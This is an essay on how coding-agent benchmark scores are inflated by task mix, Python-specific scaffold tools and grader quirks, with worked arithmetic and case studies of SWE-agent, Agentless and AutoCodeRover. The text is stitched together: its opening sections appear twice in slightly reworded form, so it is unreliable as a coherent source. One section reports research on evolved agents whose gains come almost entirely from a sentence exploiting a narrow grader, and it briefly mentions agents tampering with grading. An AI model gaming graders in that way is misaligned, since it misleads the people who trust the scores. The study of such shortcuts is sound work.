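# How AI agents exploit narrow shortcuts in benchmarks: detection and design

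## What does it mean for an agent to exploit the make-up of a benchmark?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for grading attempts at them. Researchers run a system on all the tasks and report its pass rate, which is the share it solves according to the grader. Programming suits this method because a grader can run code and check what it does. Developers of AI models rely on a handful of programming benchmarks to describe how good their models are. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, note that the model card for OpenAI's GPT-5 gave results on only two of them.

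A benchmark's make-up, or task mix, is the share of its tasks that falls into each group, such as a programming language, software project or type of task. If nine in ten tasks are in Python, a change that helps with Python can raise the score a lot even if it hurts performance in every other language. Someone who tunes a system against such a benchmark can therefore raise its score without making it better at the work its users have, and may even make it somewhat worse. This can happen without anyone intending it.

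### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. To fix a bug in a real program, it needs software that opens files, runs commands and feeds back the results. The model and that software together are an agent, and everything in the agent except the model (prompts, tools, memory, control code) is the scaffold. One scaffold that recurs in this literature is SWE-agent. Its tools include a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor with a built-in checker for faulty code, and a command that searches a directory for a string (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*).

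Scaffolds differ in how much they leave to the model. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two designs. In one, the model acts over many turns, looks at the result of each action and decides when to stop. In the other, programmers set the steps in advance: find the faulty code, write a repair, write tests. The standard example of this second design is a system named Agentless. A fixed workflow contains more of its designers' assumptions about the tasks, so it probably suits some benchmarks much better than others.

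Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, write the quantity of interest down formally. Running agent a on task τ gives an outcome r(a, τ), which is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails. The expected utility of the agent is then

U(a) = E[r(a, τ)], for tasks τ from a distribution D.

A pass rate estimates U(a) from the tasks that happen to be in the benchmark. (SWE-bench, the project behind two of the benchmarks below, publishes the pass rate as "% Resolved".) U(a) also depends on the distribution D, which is easy to forget, so the same agent has a different utility under a different D.

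Changing only the scaffold can also shift the pass rate substantially. Brand and Denain cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet rising from 62.3% to 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified with a custom scaffold, and GPT-4o rising from 23% with SWE-agent to 33.2% with Agentless. They measured DeepSeek R1-0528 at 33% with their own tooling, while DeepSeek reports 57.6% with Agentless. Part of that last gap probably comes from extra computation, because the Agentless results that Yang and colleagues collect, including this one, used 40 candidate patches and 40 tests per task. Liu and colleagues report an even larger gain on Aider Polyglot, where they raised a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3% by having an automated search rewrite the scaffold without changing the model.

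Gains like these may be sound, but the scaffold is the part of an agent that developers can most easily fit to a given set of tasks, and a single leaderboard score combines its contribution with the model's. The SWE-bench team has responded by keeping separate rankings. The full leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified includes everything from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review them, while a second view compares models that all run in the same minimal environment.

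### What three coding benchmarks contain

SWE-bench Verified has been the best-known test of coding agents, although OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains why. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes the benchmark's 500 tasks, which human annotators checked and found sound. Each task starts from a real issue, which is a bug report or request filed against an open-source project on GitHub. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch. The grader applies the patch, then checks that the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and that the tests that passed before still do.

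All 500 tasks are in Python and come from 12 projects. (The post that introduced SWE-bench Multilingual gives 17, but the other accounts agree on 12.) The web framework Django supplies 46% of the tasks by Shibaev and colleagues' count. Brand and Denain report that the five largest projects supply over 80% and the five smallest about 8%. They also cite an Amazon analysis that classes 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as restructuring of existing code. Annotators judged that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. So the typical task is a small, clearly described, rather old bug in a well-known Python project. In Brand and Denain's reading, a near-perfect score would show that models can fix small to medium issues in Python repositories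 without help.

Aider Polyglot has a quite different mix of tasks. It replaced an earlier benchmark of 133 Python exercises for Aider, an open-source tool for programming with a language model in the terminal (Aider, 2024). The tasks come from Exercism, an online platform for learning to program. Seven models each tried all 697 Exercism exercises in six languages, and the benchmark keeps the 225 that at most three models solved. These are 49 tasks in JavaScript, 47 in Java, 39 in Go, 34 in Python, 30 in Rust and 26 in C++. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model gets two attempts at each exercise and sees the test results from the first before making the second.

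Aider Polyglot covers six languages, but all its tasks are exercises from one platform, and the model has to return its edits in a prescribed format. Aider reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct used the correct format in 71.6% of cases, o1 in 91.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 100%. A scaffold that only corrected the formatting would quite likely raise the lower of these scores in all six languages at once.

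SWE-bench Multilingual follows the SWE-bench procedure but has no Python tasks. Its 300 tasks cover nine languages and come from 42 repositories, each of which stores one project's code and history. According to SWE-bench's *Multilingual leaderboard*, 44 tasks are in Ruby, 42 in Go, 30 in C and 12 in C++, with 43 each in Java, PHP, Rust and JavaScript/TypeScript combined. No project dominates, as the largest contributors in the repository list, Lombok and Preact, supply only 17 tasks each. Most fixes are still small, with a median of 10 changed lines, because the collection method favours well-defined issues with clear tests.

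| | SWE-bench Verified | Aider Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 225 | 300 |
| Languages | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Python share | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Where the tasks come from | 12 projects | one exercise platform | 42 projects |
| Largest single project | Django, 46% | (separate exercises) | Lombok and Preact, 6% each |
| Kind of task | mostly small bug fixes | hard self-contained exercises | mostly small fixes |

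The SWE-bench post that introduced the Multilingual set says one motive for it was that existing agent frameworks often rely on Python-specific tooling, "effectively overfitting to SWE-bench Verified". This observation comes from someone who worked with these agents, but the post contains no experiment that removes the Python tooling from an agent and measures the effect.

Figures in the same post do show how much the task mix alone affects the score. SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 128 of the 300 tasks, or 42.7%. It solved 58.1% of the Rust tasks and 53.5% of the Java tasks, but only 31.0% in Go and 28.6% in C and C++ together. The same runs would have scored 55.8% on a benchmark of only the Rust and Java tasks, and 29.8% on one of only the Go, C and C++ tasks. The post acknowledges that the tasks in some languages may simply be harder, so these aren't necessarily pure differences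 in language skill. Multilingual benchmarks are also fairly recent. *Multi-SWE-bench* (Zan, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which presents another one, observed that most benchmarks built on resolving issues focus almost exclusively on Python.

### Shortcuts, then and now

The idea of a shortcut predates coding agents. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) used the term to group several odd failures in image recognition and language processing. One network recognised cows well on grassland but poorly elsewhere because it relied on the grass. Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from signs such as a metal token in the image, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

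Geirhos and colleagues place shortcuts within a classification of decision rules. Some rules don't work on the training data. Others work on the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended solution still works. In their toy example, they train a network to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns to classify by position instead of shape. It still does well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy falls to chance when position no longer predicts shape.

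A common safeguard is to hold out some tasks, keeping them from the agent, its developers and any automated search until the final measurement. If the held-out tasks have the same make-up as the others, a shortcut will work on them too. For example, holding out 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would not expose a trick that works only in Python.

The idea of a shortcut has to be broader to cover agents. Geirhos and colleagues wrote mostly about rules that a network learns in training, though they also discussed a related case, a game-playing algorithm that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing. In an agent, the equivalent may be a line in a prompt, a tool, or a step in a fixed workflow. A programmer may have added it in good faith, or it may have come from agent evolution, an automated loop that proposes changes to an agent's scaffold and keeps those that score higher.

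In all of these cases, a shortcut is a behaviour that raises a benchmark score by exploiting a regularity of that benchmark, without a matching gain in the skill that people take the score to measure. The regularity can be in the task mix, as when most tasks are in one language, or in the grading, as when the grader accepts only one way of writing the answer. A behaviour that brings some real improvement is still a shortcut if it raises the score by more than that improvement warrants.

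Under the last clause of the definition, whether a behaviour counts as a shortcut also depends on the claim, and I think this is unavoidable.

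## What does it mean for an agent to exploit the make-up of a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a procedure for grading attempts at them. Researchers run a system on all the tasks and report the pass rate, which is the share of tasks that the grader counts as solved. Programming suits this method because a grader can run code and check what it does. Developers of AI models rely on a handful of programming benchmarks to describe how good their models are. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, note that the model card for OpenAI's GPT-5 gave results on only two programming benchmarks.

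A benchmark's make-up, or task mix, is the share of its tasks that falls into each group, such as a programming language, software project or type of task. If nine in ten tasks are in Python, a change that helps with Python can raise the score a lot even if it hurts performance in every other language. Someone who tunes a system against such a benchmark can end up, even without intending to, with a higher score but a system that is no better, or even somewhat worse, at the work its users have.

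### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. To fix a bug in a real program, it needs software around it that opens files, runs commands and feeds back the results. The model together with that software is an agent, and everything in the agent except the model (prompts, tools, memory, control code) is the scaffold. SWE-agent is one of the scaffolds that recur in this literature. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), its tools include a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that checks for faulty code, and a command that searches a directory for a string.

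Scaffolds differ in how much they leave to the model. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang et al., 2025) contrasts two designs. In one, the model acts over many turns, looks at the result of each action and decides when to stop. In the other, the model follows steps that programmers set in advance: find the faulty code, write a repair, write tests. The standard example is a system named Agentless. A fixed workflow builds in more of its designers' assumptions about what the tasks will look like, so it probably suits some benchmarks much better than others.

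Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, write the quantity of interest down formally. Running agent a on task τ gives an outcome r(a, τ), which is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails. The expected utility of the agent is then

U(a) = E[r(a, τ)], for tasks τ from a distribution D.

A pass rate estimates U(a) from the tasks in the benchmark. SWE-bench, the project behind two of the benchmarks below, publishes it as "% Resolved". It is easy to forget that U(a) depends on the distribution D, so the same agent has a different utility under a different D.

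Changing only the scaffold can also change the pass rate substantially. Brand and Denain cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet rising from 62.3% to 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified with a custom scaffold, and GPT-4o rising from 23% with SWE-agent to 33.2% with Agentless. They measured DeepSeek R1-0528 at 33% with their own tooling, while DeepSeek reports 57.6% with Agentless. Part of that last gap probably comes from extra computation, because the Agentless results that Yang and colleagues collect, including this one, used 40 candidate patches and 40 tests per task. Liu and colleagues raised the score of a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3% on the Aider Polyglot benchmark by having an automated search rewrite the scaffold while leaving the model unchanged.

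Gains like these may be sound, but developers can fit the scaffold to a given set of tasks more easily than any other part of an agent, and a single leaderboard score combines the scaffold's contribution with the model's. The SWE-bench team has responded by keeping separate rankings. The full SWE-bench Verified leaderboard includes everything from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review them, while a second ranking compares models run in the same minimal environment.

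### What three coding benchmarks contain

SWE-bench Verified has been the best-known test of coding agents, although OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives the reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes the benchmark's 500 tasks, which human annotators checked and found sound. Each task starts from a real issue, which is a bug report or request filed against an open-source project on GitHub. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch. The grader applies the patch and checks that the tests that failed because of the bug now pass, and that the tests that passed before still pass.

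All 500 tasks are in Python and come from 12 projects. (The post that introduced SWE-bench Multilingual gives 17, but the other accounts agree on 12.) By Shibaev and colleagues' count, 46% of the tasks come from the web framework Django. Brand and Denain add that the five largest projects make up over 80% of the tasks and the five smallest about 8%. They also cite an analysis in which Amazon classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as restructuring of existing code. Annotators judged that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. The typical task is therefore a small, clearly described, fairly old bug in a well-known Python project. Brand and Denain think a near-perfect score would show only that models can fix small to medium issues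 in Python repositories without help.

Aider Polyglot has a different mix of tasks. Aider (2024), the project behind the open-source programming assistant Aider, built it to replace an earlier benchmark of 133 Python exercises. The new tasks come from Exercism, an online platform for learning to program. Seven models each tried all 697 of its exercises in six languages, and the developers kept the 225 that three or fewer models solved. Of these, 49 are in JavaScript, 47 in Java, 39 in Go, 34 in Python, 30 in Rust and 26 in C++. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model gets two attempts at each exercise and sees the test results from the first before making the second.

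Aider Polyglot's tasks span six languages, but they are all exercises from one platform, and the model has to return its edits in a prescribed format. Aider reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct used the correct format in 71.6% of cases, o1 in 91.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 100%. A scaffold that only tidied up the formatting would quite likely raise the lower of these scores, and it could do so in all six languages at once.

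SWE-bench Multilingual follows the SWE-bench procedure but has no Python tasks. Its 300 tasks cover nine languages and come from 42 repositories, each of which stores one project's code and history. According to SWE-bench's *Multilingual leaderboard*, 30 are in C, 12 in C++, 42 in Go, 43 in Java, 43 in JavaScript or TypeScript, 43 in PHP, 44 in Ruby and 43 in Rust. No project dominates, since the largest contributors, Lombok and Preact, supply 17 tasks each. Most fixes are still small, with a median of 10 changed lines, because the collection method favours well-defined issues with clear tests.

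| | SWE-bench Verified | Aider Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 225 | 300 |
| Languages | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Python share | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Where the tasks come from | 12 projects | one exercise platform | 42 projects |
| Largest single project | Django, 46% | (separate exercises) | Lombok and Preact, 6% each |
| Kind of task | mostly small bug fixes | hard self-contained exercises | mostly small fixes |

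The SWE-bench post that introduced the Multilingual set says one of its motives was that existing agent frameworks often rely on Python-specific tooling, "effectively overfitting to SWE-bench Verified". This is an observation from a developer who worked with these agents. The post contains no experiment that removes the Python tooling from an agent and measures what happens.

The same post's figures do show how much the task mix alone affects a score. SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 128 of the 300 tasks, or 42.7%. It solved 58.1% of the Rust tasks and 53.5% of the Java tasks, but only 31.0% in Go and 28.6% in C and C++ together. If the benchmark had contained only its Rust and Java tasks, the same runs would have scored 55.8%. With only the Go, C and C++ tasks, they would have scored 29.8%. The post acknowledges that the tasks in some languages may be harder, so the differences may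 not reflect language skill alone. In *Multi-SWE-bench*, another benchmark in several languages, Zan, Huang and colleagues (2025) observed that most benchmarks for resolving issues focus almost exclusively on Python.

### Shortcuts, then and now

The idea of a shortcut is older than coding agents. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) used the term to group several odd failures in image recognition and language processing. One network recognised cows well on grassland but not elsewhere, because it relied on the grass. Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from signs such as a metal token in the image, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

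Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the data on which they work. Some rules fail on the training data. Others work there but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended solution still works. In their toy example, they train a network to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training pictures are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so the network learns the positions and ignores the shapes. New pictures with the same arrangement don't reveal the problem, but the network's accuracy falls to chance when the experimenters break the link between position and shape.

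A common safeguard is to use held-out tasks, which the agent, its developers and any automated search don't see until the final measurement. If these tasks have the same make-up as the others, a shortcut that exploits this make-up will work on them too. For example, all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are in Python, so holding out 100 of them would not expose a trick that works only in Python.

The idea has to be broadened somewhat to cover agents. Geirhos and colleagues wrote mostly about rules that a network learns in training. In an agent, the equivalent may be a line in a prompt, a tool, or a step in a fixed workflow. A programmer may have added it in good faith, or it may come from agent evolution, an automated loop that proposes changes to an agent's scaffold and keeps those that score higher.

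A shortcut is a behaviour that raises a benchmark score through a regularity in that benchmark, without a matching gain in the skill that people take the score to measure. The regularity can be in the task mix, as when most tasks are in one language, or in the grading, as when the grader accepts only one way of writing the answer. A behaviour that brings some real improvement still counts as a shortcut if it improves the score by more.

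On this definition, whether something is a shortcut depends partly on what people claim the score shows, and this seems unavoidable. A search tool that parses only Python, for example, is a language-specific heuristic, meaning a rule or tool that helps in only one programming language. A firm whose code is all in Python may want this tool, and for that firm the points it adds on SWE-bench Verified are legitimate. They become misleading when someone presents them as evidence of general programming skill. This is a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability that its users say it measures.

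### Narrow gains and empty gains

A score can overstate an improvement in two ways. In one, the agent has got better at something, but people claim more than that. Shibaev and colleagues call the distance between score and claim the "meaning gap". Their example is Qwen3-Coder, a coding model whose developers reported results on eight coding tasks, five of them closely related to SWE-bench, and summed these up as "exceptional performance in both coding and agentic tasks". An independent blog then took the model's 67% on SWE-bench as a sign that Chinese models were winning. Each step is fairly small, but together they turn a result about resolving issues into a claim about who is ahead in AI.

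Shibaev and colleagues also looked at models trained further on records of agents resolving issues, such as Skywork-SWE. It solves 38.0% of SWE-bench Verified, while its base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solves 7.0%. They then tested both on repairing broken methods in Django, the project that supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. The base model repaired 47.4% and Skywork-SWE 41.8%. On filling in missing Django methods, Skywork-SWE was ahead, with 68.8% against 64.1%. Each model had one attempt per task, so differences of a few points may be noise. Still, the extra training seems to have taught the model a good deal about resolving SWE-bench-style issues and not much else about Django code. Both sets of tasks are in Python, so this is evidence that the gains are narrow in task type, not in programming language. It concerns the model's training rather than a scaffold, since the Django tests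 didn't use one.

In the other case, the gain reflects hardly any skill. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, describe an evaluation shortcut more narrowly than the definition above, as a single behaviour that earns credit on most tasks of a benchmark at once. They audited the largest reported gains from agent evolution on twelve benchmarks. Because an evolved agent may carry many new instructions, they chose the one that looked most responsible for the gain and added only that sentence to the original agent. Across 27 pairs of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points, the added sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The sentence typically adapted the agent's answers to a grader that accepted only one format, or to a version of the benchmark that differed from the official one.

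Zeng and colleagues then repaired the evaluations, by restoring the official version or by grading answers on their meaning, and rescored the same agents. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. This is strong evidence that scores can rise a lot without any gain in skill. These agents mostly exploited the form of the answer, so the result isn't evidence about Python.

Writing an answer in the required format is a skill too, and it matters when a program has to read the answer. But a person who reads that an agent has improved by 17.6 points at working with spreadsheets will not take that to mean it has learned where to put the answer. In practice, narrow and empty gains differ in who benefits. A team with a backlog of Python issues can use Skywork-SWE's narrow gain and correct the exaggeration by making a smaller claim, whereas an empty gain doesn't support even a smaller claim.

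### Recalled answers and interference with the grader

According to Shibaev and colleagues, a high score on SWE-bench Verified might reflect ability that carries over to other coding work, ability limited to this family of tasks, an inadvertent fit to the benchmark's format or workflow, accidental contamination, or some mixture of these. Contamination means that a model's training data includes a benchmark's tasks or answers. Brand and Denain rate this risk as high for SWE-bench Verified because the issues and their fixes have been on the public web for years.

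Recalling an answer and using a shortcut both raise a score without the skill that should go with it. Recall helps only with tasks the model has met before, while a shortcut helps with any task that shares the regularity, including tasks written after the model finished training. If someone collected 100 new Python issues from this month, an agent that relied on recall would lose its advantage on them, but an agent with a Python-only trick would keep it. Adding new tasks therefore guards against recall but not against shortcuts, unless the new tasks also have a different make-up. Interference with the grader, in which an agent earns credit by tampering with the scoring itself, is a separate problem that doesn't depend on the task mix.

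### How much a narrow trick inflates a score

A pass rate is a weighted average of the pass rates in each group of tasks, so a little arithmetic gives the size of the effect. Let w be a group's share of the benchmark, v its share of the work that people really use the agent for, and D the change in pass rate that some modification brings about in that group. Then, summing over the groups:

- change in score = Σ wD
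- change in usefulness = Σ vD
- inflation = Σ (w − v)D

The third line is the first minus the second. Inflation comes from groups whose share of the benchmark differs from their real share, in proportion to how much the modification changes the results in each group.

In a made-up example, a trick raises scores by 8 points on Python tasks and lowers them by 4 points on all others. On a benchmark that is 90% Python, the overall score rises by 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 4 = 6.8 points. If Python makes up only 40% of real use, the benefit in real use is 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.8 points. The benchmark therefore overstates the benefit by 6.0 points, of which 4.0 come from overcounting the gain on Python and 2.0 from undercounting the loss elsewhere. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues surveyed 171 results from nine papers on agent evolution and found that the proposed method led its strongest competitor by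 a median of 3.4 points.

The trick breaks even where 8p = 4(1 − p), with p as the Python share, which gives p = 1/3. Anyone who selects agents by their score will keep the trick on a benchmark with more Python than that and throw it out on a benchmark with less. In general, a trick that gains g points in one group and loses c points in the rest pays off whenever the group's share exceeds c/(g + c). If one assumes that the same 8 and −4 hold for every set of tasks, the three coding benchmarks would give opposite verdicts on it:

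| Set of tasks | Python share | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | +8.0 points |
| The 90% benchmark in the example | 90% | +6.8 |
| Real use in the example | 40% | +0.8 |
| Aider Polyglot | 15% | −2.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 0% | −4.0 |

An all-Python benchmark can't show how much the trick hurts the agent's performance in other languages. The score rises by the same 8 points whether the agent loses 4 points in those languages or 40, however carefully the benchmark is run. The benchmark can't show improvements in those languages either, so a developer who spends a month making an agent work properly in Rust will see no change on SWE-bench Verified, and may well conclude that the month was wasted.

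The same arithmetic applies to projects within a language. Django accounts for 46% of SWE-bench Verified, or 230 tasks. A trick that adds 10 points on Django tasks and does nothing for the others would raise the total score by 4.6 points, or 23 tasks, but would not help a user whose code has no connection with Django. The total would still rise if the trick lowered the score on the other eleven projects by up to about 8.5 points.

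The formula does rest on an assumption, which is that a point gained in some group on the benchmark is worth a point in the same group in real use. For a narrow gain this is reasonable. It fails for an empty one, where the grader gives credit that a user would not. To allow for that, let R be the change in a group in real use, as distinct from the change D on the benchmark. The inflation then has two parts:

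inflation = Σ (w − v)D + Σ v(D − R)

The first part comes from the task mix and the second from credit without skill. Suppose a formatting trick adds 17.6 points in every group under a faulty grader but is really worth 0.8, using the two medians from Zeng and colleagues as example values. Because D is the same in every group, the first part is zero, and the second accounts for all 16.8 points of inflation. Adding more languages to the benchmark would not reduce that inflation. Repairing the grader would remove it, but a repaired grader on an all-Python benchmark would still pass the Python trick.

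## What do such shortcuts look like in agents that people have built?

The Python trick in that example is fictional, but early coding agents did contain parts that worked only on Python. Their developers added these parts openly and for sensible reasons. Three examples from 2024 are SWE-agent, Agentless and AutoCodeRover. All three have published results on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 Python tasks from the original SWE-bench.

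### The syntax check in SWE-agent

Early agents often broke the code they were editing. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) ran their agent with GPT-4 Turbo on the 2,294 tasks of the full SWE-bench, and 51.7% of the runs included at least one failed edit. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after a single failure the chance fell to 57.2%.

SWE-agent's edit command tries to stop this early. The model gives a range of lines and the text that should replace them, and then:

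1. The scaffold makes the change in the file.
2. It runs flake8, a program that looks for errors in Python code. The developers switched on only the serious ones, such as invalid syntax, wrong indentation and undefined names.
3. If flake8 finds nothing, the change stays and the model sees the updated part of the file.
4. If flake8 finds an error, the scaffold undoes the change. The model sees the error, the code as it would have looked and the original code, and can try again.

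This suits Python well because indentation is part of its syntax, so a few missing spaces can break a file, and Python projects usually have no separate compile step that would catch the mistake. But the check also makes some edits harder. To remove an argument from a function, a model has to remove every use of it first, or do everything in one edit, because otherwise flake8 finds an undefined name and the scaffold rejects the change.

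When Yang and colleagues removed the check, the pass rate on SWE-bench Lite fell from 18.0% (54 tasks) to 15.0% (45 tasks). When they removed the whole edit command, it fell to 10.3%. Such direct evidence about a language-specific heuristic is rare, but a difference of nine tasks is small. The standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points if the two results are treated as independent samples. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, because both versions attempted the same tasks.

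SWE-agent's instructions to the model describe a check for Python files only. An edit to a Go or Rust file presumably goes through unchecked, and a missing brace stays there until something compiles the code. If flake8 did run on Go files, it would reject nearly every edit, since Go code is not valid Python. SWE-agent also gives the model a Linux shell where it can run the Go or Rust compiler, but the compiler runs only if the model issues the command. The agent probably still works in those languages but leaves more mistakes uncorrected.

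Some evidence suggests that the loss is small. Yang and colleagues also tried SWE-agent on HumanEvalFix, a set of short debugging exercises, where it solved 87.7% in Python, 89.7% in JavaScript and 87.9% in Java. On this test, the agent as a whole did no better in Python than in the other two languages. But a bad edit probably does less damage in these exercises, which are a few dozen lines long, than in a file of 3,000 lines.

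The developers finalized the design using examples from SWE-bench's development split and reported results on the test split. Both splits contain only Python code, so using a separate test split could not show how much of the design depends on Python.

### Outlines and votes in Agentless

Agentless depends on Python in more places. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a fixed workflow that narrows the search for a bug in stages. The model first sees a tree of file and folder names and picks the suspicious files. A second method adds candidates by comparing the issue's text with pieces of code. For each chosen file, the model then gets a "skeleton" that shows the headers of classes and functions without their contents. It picks the relevant parts, reads them in full and chooses where to edit.

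When the model read outlines, the correct location was still among the candidates after this stage in 58.3% of tasks, at a cost of 2 cents per task. When it read complete files instead, the figures were 53.7% and 15 cents. Xia and colleagues suspect that long inputs confuse the model. These percentages measure how often the workflow keeps the correct location among the candidates, so they don't translate directly into solved tasks.

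Agentless then chooses one of its 40 candidate patches. It discards patches that break existing tests and prefers those that pass a new test, which the model has written to reproduce the bug. From the remaining patches, it picks the most frequent one. Two patches may make the same fix and differ only in comments or spacing, so Agentless converts each into a standard form before counting them. It uses Python's built-in ast library to parse the code into a syntax tree, which represents the code's structure, and then turns the tree back into text.

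On SWE-bench Lite, voting alone solved 77 tasks. Adding the existing tests raised this to 81, and adding new tests that the model wrote raised it to 96. The example test that Xia and colleagues show is a stand-alone Python script that imports the project, tries the faulty behaviour and prints whether the bug is still there. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the outline or the syntax tree on the pass rate.

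Agentless would run into trouble at several points on a Go or Rust repository. *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (2026), which compares methods for finding the files to change, lists the input to Agentless's file stage as "repository structure, Python files". If the default workflow considers only Python files, it has almost nothing to choose from in a Rust project, and the run fails before the model writes any code. Even without that restriction, the ast library can't parse Rust, so fixes that differ only in their comments would be counted separately in the vote. The test stage would also need changes, because a Rust test has to compile as part of a project before it can run. These problems are inferred from the design, since Xia and colleagues tested Agentless only on Python tasks.

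SWE-agent would therefore lose a safety check with no obvious sign, while an unmodified Agentless might not work at all, which would be easy to notice.

### Code search in AutoCodeRover

AutoCodeRover builds knowledge of the programming language into its search tools. *AutoCodeRover* (2024) lists tools that let the model search for a class by name, a method, a method within a particular class or file, or a snippet of code. The model starts with searches based on the issue's wording and uses the results to choose the next ones. If an issue says that UUIDField's to_python method returns the wrong value, the model can request that method in that class and receive only its code. A text search for "to_python" in a large project would also return every other class's version and every line that calls one of them.

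This probably saves a lot of reading. In the results that Xia and colleagues collected for SWE-bench Lite, AutoCodeRover with GPT-4 solved 57 tasks and used about 39,000 tokens (units of text) per task, while SWE-agent with GPT-4 solved 54 and used about 245,000 per task. The agents differ in many ways besides search, so this comparison doesn't measure what the search tools contribute.

To find a method inside a class, the software has to detect where classes and methods begin and end. The natural way to do this is with a syntax tree, but a Python parser can't build one for Go or Rust. A new parser would solve only part of the problem, because the requests are designed for code organised in classes. Go has no classes, and its methods are defined outside the type they belong to, possibly in another file. In Rust, methods sit in separate blocks, and one type may have several. Whoever adapts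 the tool has to decide what "this method in this class" should mean in these languages. The search for a snippet needs no such decision and could work in any language.

### Moving the agents to other languages

When Zan and colleagues built Multi-SWE-bench, they wanted to test the open-source agents Agentless, SWE-agent and OpenHands, which they describe as "specifically designed for Python". They therefore made adapted versions named MagentLess, MSWE-agent and MopenHands.

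They also made changes unrelated to parsers. In MSWE-agent, they shortened very long outputs, which had threatened to make runs unstable. In both MSWE-agent and MopenHands, they added a file that tells the version-control system Git to ignore compiled files, presumably to keep them out of the patch. An agent of this type submits the difference between the project before and after its work. In a C++ or Rust project, it has to build the program to test it, and the build leaves large files behind. Python projects rarely have this problem, so the agents' language-specific assumption that there are no compiled files went unnoticed as long as every task was in Python.

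Adapting agents to new benchmarks is still somewhat awkward. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) still uses MSWE-agent and a version of MopenHands to test on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. It dropped MopenHands for SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with tasks in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript, because of "persistent integration issues".

Other teams have moved to simpler scaffolds. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) describes mini-SWE-agent, a successor to SWE-agent, as about equally good but with simpler control flow. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which presents a model for scientific work, uses mini-SWE-agent for both SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. If a simple scaffold does as well as an elaborate one, the special tools of 2024 probably matter less with current models, which may be strong enough to do without the guard against bad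 edits that GPT-4 Turbo needed.

Recent pass rates in less common languages fit this view. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) tested nine models on 202 tasks in 13 languages that existing benchmarks barely cover, from Clojure to Swift, using a scaffold similar to SWE-agent. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 81.5% on average over three attempts per task, with results ranging from 66.7% in F# to 100% in Erlang. Clearly, an agent of this general type no longer needs Python to do well. The benchmark has no Python tasks, so the same agent might do even better on Python.

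The differences between its languages also depend on the model. Here are five of the thirteen:

| Language | Tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen 3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erlang | 12 | 100.0% | 86.1% | 58.3% |
| Haskell | 14 | 92.9% | 83.3% | 52.4% |
| Clojure | 13 | 82.1% | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Swift | 13 | 69.2% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| F# | 16 | 66.7% | 81.3% | 29.2% |

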